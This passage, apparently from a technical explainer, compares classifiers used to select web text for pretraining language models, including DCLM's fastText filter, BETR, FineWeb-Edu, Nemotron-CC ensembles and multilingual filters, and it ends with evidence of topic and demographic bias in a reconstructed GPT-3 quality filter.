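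The team's main measure, CORE, is the average score on 22 tasks, including school science questions, reading comprehension and commonsense puzzles. Li and colleagues rescale the accuracy on each task so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. For example, 60% accuracy on a four-choice test becomes (60 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 47%. EXTENDED is the same kind of average over all 53 tasks, which include more mathematics and some expert-level science. MMLU is plain accuracy on four-choice questions in 57 subjects, so guessing gives 25%.

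Li and colleagues trained their fastText filter on 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative. The positive examples were 100,000 items from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and 100,000 from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each ELI5 question with its top-voted answer and kept only questions with at least three comments and a top answer scoring at least five. The negative examples were random pages from the team's reproduction of RefinedWeb, a web collection cleaned with rules and deduplicated. The classifier scores every page, and the pipeline keeps only the top 10%, with no Pareto draw to retain some lower-scoring pages.

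The table compares this filter with seven alternatives at the smaller size.

| Filter | Basis of the ranking | CORE | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Resemblance to OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 30.2 | 15.4 |
| Top-k average logits | A transformer's confidence that each word is among a few likely ones | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| Perplexity | Predictability under the same transformer | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| AskLLM | A language model's yes or no on whether the page suits training | 28.6 | 14.3 |
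| None | RefinedWeb reproduction only | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| Linear classifier on BGE embeddings | Meaning of the page, from a neural network | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Semantic deduplication | Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| PageRank | Links to the page's site, top 20% kept | 26.1 | 12.9 |

The fastText filter did best on both measures, and it takes far less compute to run than AskLLM, which the team ran with a 7-billion-parameter model. But its lead is small, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently study the variation between training runs. The transformer behind the perplexity filter learned from Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, while the fastText classifier learned from instructions and explanations. The table therefore does not show how much of the 1.2-point gap between these two filters comes from the classifier and how much from the reference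 texts.

At the larger size, Li and colleagues varied the reference set and kept the classifier the same. The "GPT-3-like mix" combines Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books. The last row comes from a separate experiment in the paper that used the same learning rate and weight decay.

| Reference set | Share kept | CORE | MMLU | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
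| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-3-like mix | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |
| No quality classifier | – | 38.3 | 25.4 | – |

The choice of reference set changed the CORE score by more than six points, and all three conventional reference sets scored lower than using no quality classifier. This suggests that once rules and deduplication have removed the worst pages, selecting for resemblance to Wikipedia is a poor use of a classifier, at least as measured by CORE. It does not show that the original GPT-3 filter did harm, because OpenAI applied that filter to raw Common Crawl, which contains much more junk than RefinedWeb, and the Pareto rule is softer than a cut at 10%.

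The threshold also matters. At 20%, most of the advantage over unfiltered text was gone, although EXTENDED scores were nearly the same at 10% and 15%. Word order matters less, since removing word pairs from the classifier's features lowered CORE only from 41.0 to 40.0 and raised EXTENDED slightly.

Reference texts can also share features that are unrelated to quality. About 90% of Wikipedia articles have a section headed "See Also" or "References", so a classifier could learn to identify Wikipedia articles by those words alone. Li and colleagues deleted both headings before training on Wikipedia. They also suspect that menus and other boilerplate in the negative examples could have a similar effect.

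Most of the MMLU scores in the table are close to guessing. The team trained these models before finding that a higher learning rate worked better. At the higher rate, the filter's benefit was much clearer: it raised CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3. Small experiments also seem to predict the results of larger ones fairly well. Across ten data selection methods, the scores of models with 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.956 with those of models with 6.9 billion.

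Li and colleagues also tried adding Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and Stack Exchange to the web text, as developers often do. When these sources made up a third of the data, CORE rose by 2.2 points for C4, an older and more lightly filtered web collection, but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for the text the fastText classifier had selected. The selected web pages were apparently more useful for these tests than the curated sources that earlier teams had used to define quality.

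The final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this text plus code and mathematics reached 63.7% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, trained with about 6.6 times the compute, reached 66.2%. Li and colleagues say models trained on DCLM-Baseline do less well on code and mathematics than on language tasks.

### Benchmark questions as the reference set

Li and colleagues chose OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 after trying several reference sets, because this combination gave the best benchmark results. The benchmarks therefore shaped the filter indirectly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper on work at Apple, describes a more direct method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions.

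The simplest version would train fastText to distinguish benchmark questions from web pages. When the team tried this, the classifier was 99.5% accurate because the two kinds of text look so different. But it was not a very good filter, as models trained on the data it selected averaged 59.7% on ten standard benchmarks, against 62.3% with BETR.

BETR computes embeddings for a sample of 10 million web documents and for over 14,000 questions from the benchmarks' training sets. It then ranks all the sampled documents by similarity to each question, and a document's score is its best rank for any question. BETR labels the top 10% of the sample as positive and the rest as negative, and trains a fastText classifier on these labels, since embedding the full pool would take too much compute.

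To reach the positive group, a document must rank in the top 0.002% for closeness to at least one question. In a sample of 10 million, that means being among the 200 documents closest to that question. A guide to re-caning chairs could do well under this rule because one of the ten benchmarks, PIQA, tests practical knowledge of physical tasks. Scoring documents instead by their average closeness to all questions lowered the benchmark average from 62.2% to 58.2%.

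A more accurate classifier did not make a better filter here either. A transformer with 302 million parameters predicted the labels correctly 82.4% of the time, against 75.4% for fastText. Yet the models trained on its selection averaged 61.6%, slightly below the 62.2% with fastText. Such a simple method has survived perhaps mainly because it takes little compute and, in the tests so far, stronger classifiers have not improved results enough to justify the extra compute.

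The team also used BETR with other reference texts and averaged the scores on the same ten benchmarks. Unfiltered text gave 56.0%, Wikipedia 55.9%, scientific papers from arXiv 52.6% and code from GitHub 52.3%. OpenHermes 2.5 with ELI5 gave 60.2%, and a collection of generated mathematics problems gave 60.4%. As in DCLM, instruction data raised the average but Wikipedia did not. The question-and-answer format may explain part of the gain but not all of it, because Stack Exchange has the same format and gave only 56.3%.

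BETR matched the DCLM classifier's average score with about 55% as many training operations when both selected data from the DCLM pool, and with about 40% as many on Nemotron-CC, another web collection.

Training a filter on benchmark questions may fit the training data to the test, but direct leakage does not seem to be the problem. The team used only the benchmarks' training questions and removed passages that overlapped with test questions. The results barely changed when the team used the test questions instead (62.4% against 62.3%) or skipped the removal step. Li and colleagues had similarly found that removing text that matched MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline slightly raised the MMLU score, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

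The more serious worry is that the model gets better at these tests and worse at everything else. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* provides evidence for this. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on the ten standard benchmarks and 39 others.

| Filter | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
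| BETR, aimed at the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The filter aimed at the ten standard benchmarks gave the best result on them and the worst on the other 39. The team calls this a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The effect is stronger with a single target. In a smaller experiment, data selected for MMLU gave a score of 53.0% on MMLU. The score was only 28.7%, close to guessing, with data selected for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

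The team answers the charge of narrow fitting by targeting many varied benchmarks and testing on different ones. In the second row of the table, the filter never used the ten standard benchmarks, and the model still did about as well on them as with the DCLM classifier. Results on the ten also improved as the team added more of the 39 as targets, though only after the first five. This answer is reasonable, but the 39 are also benchmarks, and many have a similar format to the ten, so the experiment shows transfer between tests rather than general usefulness.

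Judging by benchmark scores, there also seems to be no single best set of pages. The DCLM classifier and the BETR filter aimed at the 39 benchmarks gave nearly equal results, but their top tenths of documents overlapped by only 32%.

The best fraction of text to keep depends on the size of the training run. In the BETR experiments, it was about the top 3% for a run of 10^20 arithmetic operations and the top 30% for 10^23. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale gives about 12% for the larger size in the DCLM comparisons, close to the 10% that did best there. A developer who copies the 10% cut for a much larger model may therefore discard too much text.

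### Quality filters in released models

Olmo 3, released in 2025, uses a fastText quality filter. Its reference set resembles DCLM's, but the team sorts pages into tiers instead of applying a single cut-off. The BhashaKritika pipeline, also from 2025, applies a fastText quality filter to synthetic text.

Other open projects, such as PLLuM and LLM-jp-4, use different kinds of classifier. Nemotron-CC uses an ensemble of classifiers to select its high-quality portion. Li and colleagues list Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2 among later projects that built on DCLM's benchmark or selection methods.

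Comparable information is not available for most commercial models. Even the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, who publish their models' weights, had described their training data only in general terms when the DCLM paper came out. The fully open projects show that fastText quality filters were still in use in 2025, but they don't show how common these filters are among the largest models.

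## Small classifiers trained on a language model's labels

Developers can specify what they want from a web page more directly than by choosing a reference set such as Wikipedia or a Reddit forum. They write down their criteria and have a large language model grade ordinary pages against them. Grading a whole crawl this way would take too much compute, so the large model, called the teacher, grades only a sample. A small model, called the student, learns to predict the grades and then scores every page.

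### The construction of FineWeb-Edu

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes an open collection built this way, and several later projects reuse its prompt or its sample of pages. The team at Hugging Face started from FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. The teacher model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, graded 460,000 pages from one snapshot for educational value. A page earns up to five points, one for each condition it meets.

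| Point | Condition, in short |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on educational topics, even among advertisements |
| 2 | Touches on education, but may be superficial, disorganized or mixed with other material |
| 3 | Suits educational use and introduces concepts from school curricula |
| 4 | Resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, at a level no higher than grade school |
| 5 | Outstanding for teaching in primary or grade school |

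The model is prompted to justify the total briefly before stating it. Of the formats the team tried, adding up points worked best. They set the level at grade school and middle school to stop the model from favoring highly technical pages, such as scientific abstracts. A guide to re-caning chairs might get two points on this scale, because it is a tutorial but on a subject that most schools don't teach.

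In the student, a small transformer called Snowflake-arctic-embed-m turns the page into an embedding, and a linear regression computes a grade as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant. The team left the transformer unchanged and fitted only the weights and the constant, using 410,000 of the graded pages. They rounded the output to a whole number and kept pages with a grade of 3 or more, so an output of 2.6 was high enough. On the other 50,000 graded pages, the student reached an F1 score of 82% at this threshold. The score was computed against Llama's grades, so it measures agreement with the teacher, not whether the teacher's grades pick out useful training text.

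Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics cards. The filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Penedo and colleagues then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu, and accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. The large gain on ARC is not surprising, because its questions are close to what the prompt describes. The team chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise, because they also wanted good results on tests like HellaSwag that depend less on school knowledge.

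### Labels and speed in a Turkish pipeline

The Turkish pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* shows how the number of labels and the speed of the student affect the choice of classifier. Its developers needed to train a filter because hand-set rules let through grammatical but worthless text, such as gambling advertisements, and they found no ready-made quality classifier for Turkish.

A language model graded about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5. A fastText classifier trained on these grades predicted the exact grade for only about 54% of validation documents. A Turkish BERT, a small transformer fine-tuned on the same grades, predicted the exact grade for 70.7% and came within one grade for 93.9%, but it processed only 96.5 documents a second.

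The team therefore used BERT as a second teacher, training a new fastText model on about 480,000 of its keep-or-discard decisions. On a batch that BERT had not seen, the new model agreed with BERT 94.4% of the time and processed about 8,880 documents a second. At that speed, a billion pages would take about 31 hours, compared with about 120 days for BERT.

The 54% and 94.4% figures aren't comparable, because the first fastText model sorted pages into six grades, while the second sorted them into two and had 80 times as many training labels. The paper reports no loss of accuracy, but fastText's labels differed from BERT's on about one page in 18, and fastText presumably reproduced many of BERT's mistakes. To find out whether this matters, the team would have to train language models on the pages each classifier selected.

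The switch from BERT to fastText also sped up the whole pipeline by less than the factor of 90. With language checks, rules and the other steps included, the pipeline handled 430 to 590 records a second, or a billion in 20 to 27 days. If BERT had been the bottleneck, taking 120 days for a billion records, the switch made the pipeline about four to six times as fast.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, compare computing time on a larger scale. For 15 trillion tokens, they give 6,000 H100 hours for a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's and 1,000 hours for fastText on a machine with 80 CPUs. The fastText run takes 80,000 CPU hours, so it is cheaper if an H100 hour costs more than about 13 CPU hours, which it normally does.

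### Cheaper tests of the training examples

To find out whether they chose good examples for a classifier, developers usually have to filter a corpus with it and train a language model on the result. According to Wang and colleagues, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 hours. Much shorter runs can be misleading. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on HellaSwag than one trained on plain FineWeb after 8 billion tokens, but lower after 380 billion.

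Their alternative starts from a nearly finished model. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, then on another 10 billion, made up of 30% candidate text and 70% usual data. They compared the result with the same continuation on the usual data alone. Each test takes about 110 H100 hours.

However, training the starting model would take about 13,000 H100 hours at the rate of the 100-billion-token run, so a team without a suitable model would need about 12 tests to save as much compute as that training used. To check the method, Wang and colleagues also trained models from scratch on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, and the results followed similar trends. Comparing two collections provides only weak evidence for a method meant to choose among many candidates, but the approach seems sensible and saves a lot of compute per test.

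The team trained the final fastText classifier on 600,000 examples, half of them positive. The positive examples combined pages that a language model had graded highly, instruction data of the kind used in DCLM, textbooks, synthetic educational text and pages from selected websites. The negative examples came from several web collections, to make the classifier less dependent on the style of any one source. The team also retrained the classifier on its own predictions. This helped in the first round but not afterward, and they concluded that the choice of examples mattered more than repeated training.

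### Students for other languages

*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared fastText with classifiers that use embeddings. The labels came from reference sets rather than a teacher model's grades, but the comparison is relevant to choosing a student classifier in either case. The smaller reference set, MKC, combined exam questions, chat conversations and instructions written by people. The larger one, MKC+, added a big collection of machine-generated instructions.

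The team computed an embedding of each document's first 512 tokens with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer with 279 million parameters, which they did not fine-tune. One classifier fed the embedding to a small neural network with a single hidden layer. Another measured how close the embedding was to those of the reference texts. The team filtered FineWeb2 in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish with each method and trained 1-billion-parameter models on up to 119 billion tokens. The table gives the average rank over all tests and languages, where lower is better.

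| Filter | Trained on MKC+ | Trained on MKC |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on embeddings | 4.35 | 6.11 |
| fastText | 7.17 | 8.04 |
| Closeness to reference texts | 8.79 | 8.10 |
| No quality classifier | 8.72 | 8.72 |

The small network ranked clearly ahead, although ranks do not show how large the differences in accuracy were. Almost all of the extra compute goes into the embeddings, which took about 4,000 H100 hours for 20 languages. Once they exist, a new classifier trains in minutes on a CPU, and filtering all five test languages took about 60 CPU hours. A team that plans to try many filters on the same pages can reuse the embeddings for each one.

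When Messmer and colleagues applied the small network to English, it had a better average rank than DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu still gave the best results on ARC and MMLU, but its HellaSwag score was 57.0%, below the 59.3% for unfiltered FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues had this trade-off in mind when they set their threshold.

Many languages have too few good examples to train a separate classifier. Multilingual embeddings may help because a text and its translation get similar embeddings. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same kind of small network in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. They trained one classifier on many languages at once, used it to filter pretraining text for 1-billion-parameter models, and compared the results with those of single-language classifiers.

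| Language | No classifier | Single-language classifier | Multilingual classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% |

These are average accuracies with the top 10% of pages kept. Keeping 15% raised the multilingual classifier's French result to 42.1%. The multilingual classifier was trained on a broader reference set than the single-language ones, so the gains in Chinese and Spanish may come partly from the added texts.

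In a stricter test, the team filtered French text with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. The resulting model scored 41.5%, against 40.9% with the French classifier. The difference is smaller than the 0.8 points by which French results shifted when the team changed the random seed for the classifier's training sample, so it doesn't show that the Nordic classifier is better. The experiment suggests that a classifier can work about as well without any French examples.

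Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may recognize formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia or of instruction data, rather than quality itself. They also found that a classifier trained on other Romance languages agreed with the French classifier less than the Nordic one did, and suggested that grammatical similarity might interfere. The difference could also come from the reference data, since the Romance classifier used the broader reference set and the Nordic and French classifiers did not.

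Harder negative examples gave another small improvement. The team ranked pages with a first classifier, then trained a second one with negatives from the 50th to 75th percentiles, where much of the text is fluent but not very informative. In French, this raised the single-language result from 40.9% to 41.7%, a gain again about as large as the variation between random seeds.

### Grading clusters of similar pages

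A language model's grades can also be applied to pages it hasn't graded without training a classifier. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) groups pages by their embeddings and applies a small number of grades to each group.

The method first builds a tree of clusters, starting with each text as its own cluster. In each of five rounds, every cluster merges with its nearest neighbor, which gives a tree with six levels. The method then works down from the top. It draws 100 texts from each cluster it reaches, has Gemini 2.5 Flash grade them from 0 to 5, and divides the average grade by 5. With the FineWeb-Edu prompt, it keeps the whole cluster if the result is at least 0.2 and discards it if the result is at most 0.1. Otherwise, it splits the cluster and repeats these steps on each part.

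For example, a cluster of pages about furniture might have an average grade of 0.7, which gives 0.14, so the program splits it. If one part consists of repair guides with an average of 1.2, the result is 0.24 and the program keeps them all, while shop listings with an average of 0.3 give 0.06 and the program removes them. The method works only if similar pages tend to get similar grades. Busa-Fekete and colleagues found that grades became more uniform further down the tree.

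They also prove a limit on the errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average quality of the discarded text is at most

α + √(ln(1.3K/δ) / N)

where α is the threshold for discarding, K is the number of clusters in the final division and N is the number of grades per cluster. The same margin, subtracted from the threshold for keeping, gives a minimum for the text that stays. With N = 100, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.32. For the FineWeb-Edu prompt, the minimum would then be below zero, so the guarantee is empty at these settings. In practice, the team used a less cautious statistical estimate.

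The experiments used Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on 172 billion tokens from FineWeb, the Pile or C4. Filtering improved average results by 1% to 5% in relative terms. Averaged over all eight tests, the gain was about 4.4% with the FineWeb-Edu prompt and 4.6% with a more general prompt. The original FineWeb-Edu classifier produced a gain of about 1.3%.

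Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this last comparison inconclusive because Gemini graded the pages for one method and Llama 3 for the other. A fairer test would train an ordinary student on Gemini's grades. The method that used Gemini's grades may also need far more of them than a student does. The team reports only that Gemini graded fewer than 10% of the texts. Their version of FineWeb has 5.85 billion documents, so grading close to 10% would mean over 500 million grades, compared with 460,000 for FineWeb-Edu.

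### Ensembles of classifiers

Different classifiers often select different pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the documents that at least one classifier rated as high-quality, only 10.1% got that rating from both. The NVIDIA team combined several classifiers to get a larger collection for long training runs, in which a model would otherwise see the same pages many times.

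Nemotron-CC uses three classifiers, two of which follow the FineWeb-Edu design. For these two, Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B each regraded FineWeb-Edu's 460,000 labeled pages, and the team trained a linear regression on frozen embeddings to predict each model's grades. The third is the fastText classifier from DCLM. The team left out the original FineWeb-Edu classifier for licensing reasons, since its labels came from Llama 3.

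Each of the three classifiers sorts all documents into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, and a document's final score is the highest of its three group numbers. If the classifiers agreed completely, 10% of documents would score 18 or 19, and if their top two groups never overlapped, 30% would. Documents with those scores hold 24% of the tokens in the finished collection, so the classifiers seem to disagree about most of the highest-scoring pages.

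To test the ensemble, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, with web text that each classifier had rated high-quality. The last column leaves out Social IQA, a three-choice test of social common sense.

| Classifier | Share of text rated high | MMLU | Nine other tests | Without Social IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| DCLM fastText | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
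| Regression on Mixtral's grades | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| Regression on Nemotron's grades | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| Ensemble of three | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 | 61.1 |

The ensemble has the best average on the nine tests only because of Social IQA. Two of the models, including the one trained on DCLM's selection, scored about 34% on that test, which is about what guessing would give, while the others scored about 46%. Without Social IQA, the DCLM classifier alone does slightly better than the ensemble. The stronger argument for the ensemble is that it rated more than twice as much text high-quality as the DCLM classifier did, with similar results.

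Wang and colleagues did the opposite and kept only pages that several classifiers had selected. They report that this consistently improved the language model. The two findings are compatible because requiring agreement gives a smaller and probably cleaner collection, while accepting any one classifier's choice gives more text, which matters more in a long training run.

### Linear and transformer students

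Despite its small size, a fastText student is probably good enough when the task is a simple keep-or-discard decision in one language and hundreds of thousands of labels are available. In the BETR and DCLM experiments, fastText selected better training text than transformer-based classifiers did.

There is more reason to use a transformer when labels are scarce, as with the 6,000 graded Turkish documents, or when the classifier must handle languages it has no examples of. Developers can also use a transformer temporarily, to label enough pages to train a fastText model.

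Whether scoring is worth the compute also depends on the size of the training run. Messmer and colleagues needed about 1,100 H100 hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 119 billion tokens. The 6,000 hours for scoring FineWeb with embeddings would be more than five times that. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 million H100 hours. Scoring FineWeb would add only about 0.5% to that, and even a small improvement in the data could justify the extra compute.

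## What quality classifiers select and when filtering helps

Quality classifiers can raise benchmark scores. The usual explanation, that they find web pages similar to the reference set, is only partly true, even for a perfect classifier. Researchers also disagree about whether developers with enough compute should filter at all.

### What an ideal classifier computes

Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of a page x in the reference set (HQ stands for high quality) and p_LQ(x) its probability in the crawl (LQ, low quality). If half of the training examples come from each source, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from the reference set:

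s(x) = ½ p_HQ(x) / (½ p_HQ(x) + ½ p_LQ(x)) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

No classifier can do better than this score. Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)

The score rises with the density ratio r, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r. With three crawled pages for every reference page, the score would fall to r/(r + 3), but the order of the pages would stay the same.

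Suppose a guide to re-caning chairs has a probability of 0.002 in the reference set and 0.001 in the crawl, while a news report has a probability of 0.010 in both. (Real pages have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The guide has a ratio of 2 and a score of 0.67. The news report has a ratio of 1 and a lower score, 0.50, although it is five times as common in the reference set. A page can therefore get a high score partly because the crawl contains few pages like it.

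This affects what a filter keeps. Imagine a web with only three kinds of page.

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of crawl | Density ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.83 |
| News | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Advertisements | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The KL divergence of the reference set from the training text measures the extra loss on reference texts for a model that has learned the training text perfectly. It is 0.92 nats for the whole crawl and falls to 0.22 when the filter keeps the top half, which removes the advertisements. Keeping only the top tenth also removes the news, and the divergence becomes infinite because the model gives news zero probability. A real model would still give unfamiliar text some probability, but if it gave news 1%, the divergence would be 1.61, higher than with no filter.

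Importance sampling, the method behind DSIR, avoids this problem by drawing each page with probability proportional to its density ratio. Explanations then make up 10% × 5 = 50% of the sample and news 40% × 1.25 = 50%, as in the reference set.

### Benchmark accuracy and resemblance to the reference set

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found the same U-shaped curve in trained language models. Their classifier was a logistic regression on 384-dimensional embeddings, trained on equal numbers of reference documents and pages from RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They trained language models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring pages, varying the share they kept but always leaving enough text to avoid repetition.

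The team tried five reference sets. Three were general: OpenOrca, which pairs instructions with machine-written answers; KnowledgePile, a million documents chosen for their factual content; and DCLM's mix of OpenHermes and ELI5. The other two were OpenWebMath, which contains mathematical web pages, and the questions from ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test.

Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was when OpenWebMath was the reference set. There the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because it selected very specialized pages. Loss on the reference set, the texts that defined quality, fell at first and then rose again for every set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters improved accuracy on ARC-Easy but gave a higher loss on the reference set than no filter at all.

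To explain this, Nait Saada and colleagues scored the KnowledgePile documents with their own classifier and divided them by score into ten equal groups. As the filter became stricter, loss on the top group fell steadily, while loss on the bottom group rose sharply. Averaging the loss over all ten groups gives the U-curve. The low-scoring documents most resemble ordinary web pages, so a strict filter discards pages like them and in effect filters the reference set too.

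This seems to improve benchmark results. The top groups were closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space than the bottom groups were. The team also fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile and, separately, on the whole set, using the same number of tokens. Only training on the top tenth improved accuracy on ARC-Easy.

The comparison with importance sampling fits this explanation. Nait Saada and colleagues tested an importance sampling method called CRISP, which groups pages into clusters and samples each cluster in proportion to its share of the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference, CRISP gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but lower benchmark accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the reference, CRISP gave higher accuracy on ARC-Easy. Importance sampling may therefore be the better choice when the goal is to do well on the reference set itself,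 while a classifier with a cut-off may be better when the set is a proxy for something else.

The paper also claims that filtered web text can be better training data than the reference set itself, even when the reference set is large. Reference sets are usually too small to test this, so the team built a large one from the 20% of web pages that most resembled OpenOrca. They used it to train a second classifier and kept the 1% of pages that scored highest. A model trained on the 20% set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the 1% set reached 53.8%. But the large reference set was itself filtered web text, so this experiment mostly compares a loose filter with a strict one. It provides little evidence about whether filtered pages would be better training data than an equally large collection of carefully edited text.

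Most of these results also come from small models and a single benchmark. In the team's broader tests, no reference set was best on every task, although OpenHermes with ELI5 was a good general choice, as it was in DCLM.

### A test of quality without benchmarks

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition of quality based on how well a model learns. One collection is better "data-conditioned" than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second does:

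L(θ_clean, D_dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, D_dirty)

Here θ_clean and θ_dirty are models trained on the same number of samples from the clean and dirty collections, and L is the loss on the dirty collection. If training were perfect, no other collection could produce a model with a lower L than θ_dirty, because no model predicts a distribution better than one that has learned it exactly. Real training is imperfect, so a model trained on cleaner text can sometimes predict the dirty text better than one trained on the dirty text itself.

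The team first tested the definition on artificial data, shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of documents. Models trained on collections with fewer shuffled documents usually predicted collections with more shuffled documents better than models trained on the latter did. Models trained with no shuffled documents were the main exception, presumably because they had never seen shuffled text. The pattern changed little between models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so researchers can probably detect it with small models.

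Collections filtered for resemblance to OpenOrca failed the test, because training on more strictly filtered text did not make the model better at predicting lower-scoring pages. When the team trained models on separate score bands, pages with middling scores were the most useful. Models trained on them predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% of pages better than models trained on those bands themselves. This may be because the middle bands are more varied.

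The test measures how well a model predicts web pages, but developers mostly care about how well it answers questions. A classifier can therefore fail the test and still improve benchmark scores. Failure is still evidence against treating the classifier's score as a general measure of how much a model can learn from a page.

### Features the score mistakes for quality

A classifier can use any feature that separates the reference set from the crawl, such as length. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier trained on it gave short pages higher scores. Nait Saada and colleagues used only OpenOrca documents of at least 500 or 700 tokens, but the bias remained. It disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the crawled examples. They did not find this bias with KnowledgePile as the reference set.

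Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found the opposite bias in a reconstruction of the GPT-3 filter, reported in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's published description, and their version classified 91.7% of the test text correctly. They then applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. The articles vary in subject and background but belong to the same genre.

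In a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, doubling an article's length raised its quality score by 9 percentage points. Compared with articles about food, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Using first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by 5 points. A student's restaurant review would therefore tend to score well below the same student's column on a presidential election, even if both were equally well written.

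The team also compared schools, using census data on the surrounding area. Average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas. Each of the following differences goes with a one-point rise in a school's average score, with the other factors held constant:

| Factor | Difference for one point |
|---|---|
| Urban share of the county's population | 14 percentage points |
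| Adults with a college degree | 17 percentage points |
| Median home value | Twice as high |
| Number of students | About four times as many |

These effects are small separately but can add up. One public school might have 250 students in a wholly rural county, where 20% of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $100,000. Another might have 2,000 students in a wholly urban county, where the figures are 60% and $400,000. If the schools are otherwise alike, the regression predicts a gap of about 13 points. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, an article scoring 0.35 would be about twice as likely to be kept as one scoring 0.22 (1.1% against 0.6%).

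The regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample includes only schools that used one website template. Still, the result suggests that a filter can favor some groups of writers even when its developers gave it no information about those groups.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other judgements of quality. The filter gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites. On 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The scores depended far more on the essay question. For example, essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored 67 points higher than essays on the comparison question. The filter also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

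These comparisons show that "quality" here has little to do with accuracy, writing skill or literary merit. The filter may still have served its purpose, since an excellent poem can be of little use for training a language model.

### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

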